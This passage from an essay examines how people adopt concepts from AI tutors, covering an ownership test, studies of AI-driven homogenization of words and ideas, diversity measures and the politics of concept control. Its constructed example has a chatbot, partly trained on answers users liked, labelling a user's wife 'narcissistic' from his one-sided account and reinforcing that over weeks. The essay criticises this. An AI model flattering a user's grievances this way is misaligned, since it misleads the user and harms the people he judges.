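**The later self can state the best rival concept and the case against the new one.** Ruth doesn't have to agree with the rival, but someone who uses it should recognise her description. She should also be able to say what would make her stop using the new concept. Weimer explains why with the example of two people who take up heroin as an experiment. The first comes to see that the experiment is too dangerous but can't quit. The second could quit, but the drug has left her unable to see the danger. In his view, neither still controls her desire.

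The philosopher Richard Arneson would let people decide how much evidence should trigger a review. Weimer tests this with a woman who plans to reconsider her heroin use only if her husband asks her to. If he also became an addict, she ought to notice that the plan no longer made sense. A learner who plans to reconsider a concept only when the chatbot suggests doing so has a similar plan, but less reason to rely on it.

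One sign that a learner endorses a concept is that they still accept it after time away from the tutor. A few months without the chatbot would help show whether they accept the concept because it is useful or because the chatbot encouraged it. A warning straight after the lesson is no substitute for this break, since such warnings failed to undo the effect of biased writing suggestions. Nobody has established how long the break should be. Continued acceptance is weak evidence on its own, because people can hold a false belief for years, and learners may forget a good concept if they have no occasion to use it.

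A learner who fails any of the three parts has a reason to go back over the concept, perhaps with a different teacher. But someone whose family, school and friends had all pushed them in one direction might pass all three with a poor concept. Killmister's argument suggests there is little point in insisting that such a concept isn't really theirs. They may own it fully, and the remaining question is whether it serves any worthwhile need.

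### A constructed example: the narcissistic wife

In a hypothetical case, Daniel has been married to Clare for six years. She talks about her promotion all through his birthday dinner, and that night he tells a chatbot about the dinner and a few older grievances. The chatbot says that Clare sounds narcissistic. Over the next three weeks, it tells him that narcissists lack empathy, apologise only to regain control, and hardly ever change.

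In everyday talk, "narcissistic" means little more than self-absorbed. Psychiatrists diagnose narcissistic personality disorder only when they find a lasting pattern that includes at least five of nine listed traits. The chatbot applied the word by the everyday standard, based on one dinner and some grievances, but then drew the sort of conclusions that people associate with a severe disorder. So Daniel has learned a concept that is very easy to apply and has drastic consequences.

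The first part of the test is what he would have accepted before that night. If someone had told him that the chatbot would hear only his side, and that its training had partly rewarded answers users liked, he would probably still have taken its advice on what to say at breakfast, but he would not have let it decide what kind of person his wife was. He might have accepted the same concept from a counsellor who had met them both. His difficulty is with how he learned it, and he could try to learn it again in a better way.

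Daniel does worse on the second part. When asked for the best rival explanation, he reasonably says that Clare could be worn out and anxious about the new job. But the best evidence against his view is that she spent most of last year nursing her father, and he says she did that for the admiration. When a friend asks what Clare could do that would count against the label "narcissist", he thinks of an apology, then remembers that narcissists apologise to regain control, and can't think of anything else. He understands the concept and can apply it, but he has no way to tell if it doesn't fit Clare.

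For the third part, he stops discussing Clare with the chatbot for three months and keeps a list of incidents, including any that don't fit the idea that she is narcissistic. He might stop using the word. He might realize that he is bothered by her interrupting, which he can raise with her. Or he might end up with a long list, a similar account from Clare's sister, and a clear idea of what would change his mind. He could then call her narcissistic and have some claim to the concept as his own, even though he first got it from a chatbot.

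Which concept is better for Daniel also depends on what he needs. He wants to know whether things would improve if he spoke up. If he accepts the chatbot's concept, he will conclude before trying that they won't, while "self-absorbed" leaves the question open. But the milder word isn't always better. If Clare had punished him for years whenever he objected to anything, he might need a concept that led him to stop waiting for her to change, and friends who urged patience would be giving him bad advice.

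Three months is too long to wait in some marriages. A person whose partner threatens or hits them has enough reason to leave, and can work out afterwards whether "narcissistic" was the right word.

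## Checking what happens when millions learn from the same tutor

Ruth and Daniel could each come to own the concepts they learned and still classify people the same way as everyone else who uses their chatbot. Homogenization is researchers' term for a fall in the variety of words, arguments or concepts across a population. People may start to choose the same words, write in the same style, argue in the same way, or draw the boundaries of a concept in the same place, and one of these can happen without the others. A speaker who switches from "explore" to "delve" has probably not changed any concept. If Ruth starts calling honest disagreements gaslighting, her concept has changed, but someone counting her words might notice only that she says "gaslighting" more often.

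### Words and style

The best evidence of AI's influence on a whole population concerns vocabulary. For *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT edit human-written texts and compared word frequencies before and after. ChatGPT favoured "delve" most. They then searched for the words it favoured in 740,249 hours of speech, from 360,445 academic talks on YouTube and 771,591 podcast episodes.

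For each word, they built a "synthetic control" from words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids, weighted to match the word's trend before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The control estimates how often people would have said the word without ChatGPT. In the academic talks, "delve" rose significantly above its control (p = 0.010). Many of the 20 words that ChatGPT favours most became about 25 to 50 percent more common each year, while others did not change. In podcasts, "delve" rose significantly in those about science and technology, business, and education, but not in those about religion or sport.

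Some of these speakers may have been reading scripts that ChatGPT helped to write. In *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) therefore used only conversational podcasts, mostly about science and technology, and listened to a sample episode of each to check that it was unscripted. They collected 22.1 million words, half from before 2022 and half from 2023 to 2025. Of 20 words associated with AI, 14 became more common (five significantly) and six became less common (two significantly). On a weighted average, use of the 20 words rose by about 23 percent, while 87 synonyms showed no clear trend.

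Anderson and colleagues leave open whether AI caused the rise. One of the five words was "align", and people on technology podcasts had more reason to talk about aligning AI after 2022. The Lex Fridman podcast's share of the words also grew from about a fifth in the earlier period to nearly a third in the later one, so part of the change may come from who was speaking.

Both studies measured only vocabulary. On style, *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) reviews evidence that writing on Reddit and in scientific journals has become less varied. It also describes an experiment in which Indians wrote about subjects such as food with an AI's help. Their essays became more like those of Americans and lost regional details such as rituals, so the content changed as well as the style. The writers presumably still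 had the concepts they left out, but a reader who learned about Indian food from such essays might never acquire them.

### Arguments and strategies

In another experiment in the review, people who used ChatGPT to generate ideas came up with more ideas, and more detailed ones, than people working alone, but different people's ideas were more alike. Sourati and colleagues point out that there are no long-term studies of how relying on language models affects reasoning.

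Professional Go provides a longer record, because players have trained with superhuman programs for about a decade. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) analysed tournament games from 1980 to 2026. They measured "strategic tension", which is high when a single move can affect the fate of many parts of the board. They treated groups of stones and contested areas as a network. The link between two of them depends partly on how much an extra stone, placed at random, would change who was likely to control both. The tension is the network's largest eigenvalue, which grows when many places depend strongly on one another.

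Tension was fairly stable until 2007, began to rise in 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then settled at a higher level than before. AlphaGo didn't beat Lee Sedol until 2016, so it can't explain the whole rise, though weaker Go programs were already improving by 2008. Like the strongest programs, professionals now leave more of the board unresolved than their predecessors did. Simple habits, such as how far players move from the previous stone, don't seem to explain the change.

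This seems to expand what players can do. But Cerioli and colleagues also cite research on board games that linked AI both to more novel moves and to players converging on fewer patterns. A shared teacher can apparently give a community new abilities while making its members more alike.

### Measuring the variety of concepts

Ecologists measure the variety of species with the inverse Simpson index, which also works for versions of a concept. If the shares of the population that hold each version are p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then:

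effective number of versions = 1 ÷ (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

The sum in brackets is the chance that two people picked at random hold the same version. If five versions of gaslighting each have 20 percent of the population, the sum is 5 × 0.04 = 0.2, and the effective number of versions is five. If one version has 80 percent and the other four 5 percent each, the sum is 0.64 + 0.01 = 0.65, and the effective number is about 1.5. All five versions still exist, but about four in five of the people Ruth meets would hold the same one.

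A tutor could move this number in either direction. Suppose it starts with a population divided equally among five versions and wins people over evenly from each group:

| What the tutor does | Resulting shares | Effective versions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% each | 5 |
| Converts half the population to one existing version | 60%, and 10% for each of the other four | 2.5 |
| Converts a tenth of the population to a new version | 10%, and 18% for each of the old five | 5.8 |
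| Converts three-fifths of the population to a new version | 60%, and 8% for each of the old five | 2.6 |

So a new concept adds variety while few people have it, but reduces variety if it becomes dominant.

The index doesn't measure how good the versions are or how much they differ, and rare versions hardly affect it. A related measure based on Shannon entropy gives rare versions more weight, and its value for the population with the 80 percent majority is 2.2 instead of 1.5. Researchers therefore need to choose a measure before they look at the results.

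Researchers also need to know how varied people's concepts were before AI tutors. For *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023), Marti, Wu and colleagues asked 1,799 Americans questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Half answered about animals and half about politicians. People gave the same answer 88 percent of the time when they saw a question again, but two people agreed only about half the time. A statistical model that grouped people with similar answers found 5 to 13 concepts of each animal and 9 to 19 of each politician.

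The chance that two people shared a version of a concept was 14 to 70 percent for animals and 13 to 33 percent for politicians. The reciprocals give about 1.4 to 7 effective versions of an animal concept and 3 to 8 of a politician concept. These figures describe what people find similar, which is not quite the same as where they draw a concept's boundaries. Two people could disagree about whether a penguin is more like a chicken or a seal but agree on which animals are penguins.

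Marti and colleagues collected these answers in 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released. Researchers could now repeat the survey and compare people who rely heavily on one chatbot with people who use none, ideally asking them to sort quarrels as well as compare animals. They would have to make sure that participants didn't use AI to answer. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) report in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that they tried to collect human answers online for a different study and suspected that AI had written most of them.

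### Boundaries in models and in people

Some evidence already suggests that models' concepts are less varied than people's. In *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025), people and eight language models rated everyday situations that might give rise to 15 emotions on 17 dimensions. The models placed examples of the same emotion closer together than people did, and different emotions further apart. The models also agreed with one another more than different groups of people did about what each emotion is typically like. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (2024) found that most models had less varied concepts than people. The few that matched people had not had the further training that developers use to make models behave as they want. Those models are now old.

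A person who learned emotion concepts from such a tutor might come to see guilt and shame as more separate than most people do. Nobody seems to have shown that this happens. In the experiment with the invented Lindsay Syndrome, people kept making an AI's mistake after losing its help, but the experiment covered only a short session. To test for homogenization, researchers would need to follow many learners for months and check whether the learners' concept boundaries became more like each other's as well as more like the tutor's.

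### Whether machine discoveries last

Experiments on strategies give some idea of when people keep what they learn from a machine. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025), 1,155 people played a game in which they collected points by moving through a network. The best strategy was to accept several early losses of 50 points, which people tend to avoid, in order to reach moves worth 400 points each.

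The researchers set up 30 groups, each with five generations of eight players. In half the groups, three of the first eight players were machines that had learned the game by trial and error. Players in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from, without knowing which were machines.

Only one of the 600 people in the all-human groups discovered the best strategy, and four others learned it from that person. Nine of the 15 groups that started with machines kept the strategy through every generation. About 30 to 50 percent of people in each later generation of these groups described it in their own words. They had also applied it to networks they had never seen, so many of them understood the idea and were not just copying moves.

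An earlier experiment with a similar game, reported in *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues, 2022), had a different result. It used 177 people and 1,600 chains of players, and each player saw only the previous player's solution. In half of the chains, an algorithm that was more willing to accept losses took the second turn. The next player did better, but the gain quickly disappeared because people tended not to copy solutions that went against their own bias.

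The difference may depend on whether people could choose a teacher with a high score. When Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues simulated their experiment, the machines' lasting advantage disappeared if players learned from someone picked at random. It is therefore hard to predict what would happen to the broad concept of gaslighting, since couples don't get a score for classifying their quarrels well. People might choose the tutor whose concepts flatter them most, and those concepts might then last.

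In the groups with machines, every player in the last generation had learned from a machine through a chain of teachers, and no chain led back to the first human players. Little was lost in this game, because the human strategy was usually worse. In other settings, as Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues note, people may have good reasons for not exploring a strategy, such as ethical ones, and a score would not show those reasons.

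### Shared concepts and lost alternatives

Convergence might reduce diversity without affecting whether people's concepts are their own. *The convergence paradox* argues that homogenization is a property of a group, so we can't infer from it what is happening in any one person's mind. Most people learned the concept of a prime number from nearly identical textbooks, but nobody thinks it is any less theirs for that. Science and law depend on shared concepts. Doctors need to mean the same thing by the name of a disease, and courts need a settled meaning for "theft".

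An AI can also spread concepts that textbooks leave out. Sourati and colleagues recount that Menominee children in the United States often group animals by habitat and by how they depend on one another, while European-American children rely more on biological categories. A tutor could teach both groupings to children who would otherwise learn only one. It could also spread ideas that no community had before, as AlphaZero may have done for four grandmasters.

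The case for sharing concepts has limits. *Avoiding Conflict* argues that speakers can coordinate without agreeing on their concepts. The people who disagreed about finches, for example, can presumably still go birdwatching together. So the need for exact agreement in medicine is not a reason to want everyone to have the same concept of a good marriage.

The argument that convergence does threaten ownership is that it makes reflection harder. To endorse the wide concept of gaslighting, Ruth should be able to state the best rival in terms that its users would accept. If no one used the narrow concept any more, she could still reconstruct it from old books, as historians can reconstruct the theory of miasma. But a friend who uses the narrow concept can answer her objections and point out a quarrel that she has misread. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, worries that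 if models offer too little variety, people will become less able to interpret their own experiences and consider alternatives.

Having rivals nearby is not enough, though. Marti and colleagues asked people how many others would agree with each of their answers. People typically guessed about two-thirds, even for answers that hardly anyone shared. So people already overlook much of the variety around them and might not notice if it disappeared.

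Convergence therefore doesn't take a concept away from anyone, but it can make the concept harder to revise, and being able to revise it is part of owning it. This matters most in ethics and politics, where learners can't test a concept as they could on a chessboard, so they depend more on people who disagree to reveal a mistake.

### Why changing everyone's concepts should be hard

Conceptual engineers often regret having so little control over which concepts people adopt. *Conceptual Engineering and the Politics of Implementation* (Queloz and Bieber, 2021) argues on both liberal and democratic grounds that this lack of control protects people.

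The liberal part draws on the political philosopher Judith Shklar, who thought that societies should limit and divide power because those who have it so often abuse it. Someone who could easily improve everyone's concepts could also make them worse, and so could whoever held the power next. The writer Victor Klemperer described how this happened to the concept of heroism in Nazi Germany. For 12 years, newspapers, broadcasts and schoolbooks increasingly reserved the word for military daring, and nobody had to impose a definition. After the war, Klemperer met young people who sincerely wanted to correct their education but still thought of heroism this way. Like Ruth, they had learned a concept from a skewed set of examples.

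The democratic part concerns consent. A government needs the consent of the people it governs, and they decide whether to give it partly by judging whether the government's actions are legitimate. If the government could decide what people meant by "legitimate", it could choose a meaning that its own actions always satisfied. People would still consent, but their consent would no longer limit its power. Putting an elected ministry in charge of concepts would not solve this, because the ministry would shape the ideas voters used to judge it.

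Critics might reply that some existing concepts are oppressive, and that making concepts hard to change protects the oppressive ones. Queloz and Bieber answer that powerful people tend to capture new powers, and that those who benefit from oppressive concepts would use a new power over concepts to preserve them. That is a good reason not to create such a power, but it is less useful once a company already has some of it, because the question is then how to limit the company.

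Queloz and Bieber accept that some control is useful. The World Health Organization, for example, revises an international classification of diseases so that doctors, insurers and officials can coordinate. Schools also teach arithmetic partly by compulsion, though liberal democracies are more reluctant to teach political concepts that way. Where control is justified, Queloz and Bieber want those exercising it to keep to a particular domain, be open about what they are changing, and be accountable, ideally to people who can vote them out.

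A popular AI tutor can't force anyone to adopt a concept, and its influence is erratic. Some of the words ChatGPT uses most caught on in speech and others did not, and there is no sign that OpenAI wanted people to say "delve". But people used to have some protection because anyone who wanted to spread a new concept had to persuade many others. Teachers, editors and parents could each refuse to pass it on, or change it. The developer of a single tutor can reach all its users with one update, in conversations that critics don't see.

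The tutor also does badly on the three safeguards. A general chatbot isn't confined to one domain, since the same model explains fractions, marriage and the legitimacy of governments. Published rules make its developer's aims more open, but they don't show what the model will call "gaslighting". Users who dislike its concepts can leave, but they can't vote the developer out. A ministry that runs a school tutor answers to voters, though it may also be teaching future voters what a fair election is.

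### Several tutors, rival concepts and local control

If five independent companies each taught a fifth of the population a different version of the concept of gaslighting, there would be five effective versions. If four of the companies taught the same version, there would be about 1.5. So the benefit of having several tutors depends on how much what they teach differs.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that models from different developers often give strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions. In its best-known example, most metaphors about time compared it to either a river or a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this description by collecting 750 metaphors from 15 models made by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. They found one dominant comparison and many rare ones, with rivers in 80.5 percent of the answers and weavers in 13.6 percent. Among the 617 answers that stuck to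 a single metaphor, 85.1 percent used a river, so the inverse Simpson index, which measures the effective number of different metaphors, would be below 1.4.

Schaeffer and colleagues also think *Artificial Hivemind* overstates the convergence. It scored how similar two answers were and treated scores above 0.8 as a sign of convergence. But when Schaeffer and colleagues looked at pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same question, 20 to 32 percent also scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. People's answers might also be alike, since people have compared time to a river since antiquity, but no one has reliable human answers to compare with these.

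Having several tutors also helps only if learners compare them. A population could have five versions of a concept while each person has met only one, so lessons that present rival concepts may do more to help people make a concept their own than a larger choice of tutors would.

Models may be able to supply alternatives that they don't usually mention. Of the 750 answers about time, 132 offered several metaphors, and 26 of the 37 different metaphors appeared only in those answers. Asking for originality had less effect. The most effective rewordings reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48 percent to about 35 percent, but did not significantly increase the number of distinct ideas. This suggests that a tutor should list several concepts and not just look for an unusual one, although findings about metaphors for time may not apply to concepts of abuse.

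A single tutor that gave everyone the same list of rival concepts would still determine which ones people knew about. The developer could give different learners different rival concepts, so that they had something to learn from one another. Teachers or therapists could also add concepts that the model had left out.

Local control of curricula would let people outside the company make some of these choices. A Menominee school could have its tutor teach ecological groupings of animals alongside biological ones, and even a national programme such as El Salvador's could allow similar lessons. Members of the community would need to write the examples and check the lessons, because telling a model to teach from the community's point of view would not be enough. According to Sourati and colleagues, models given such instructions often reproduce only a group's average view, and sometimes outsiders'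 stereotypes of it.

Local authorities can impose concepts too. If ten equally large districts each taught a different version of "citizen", the country would have ten effective versions, but a child in any district might know only one. Parents should be able to vote out the people who choose the lessons, and pupils should sometimes study a lesson from another district and try to defend its version against their own.
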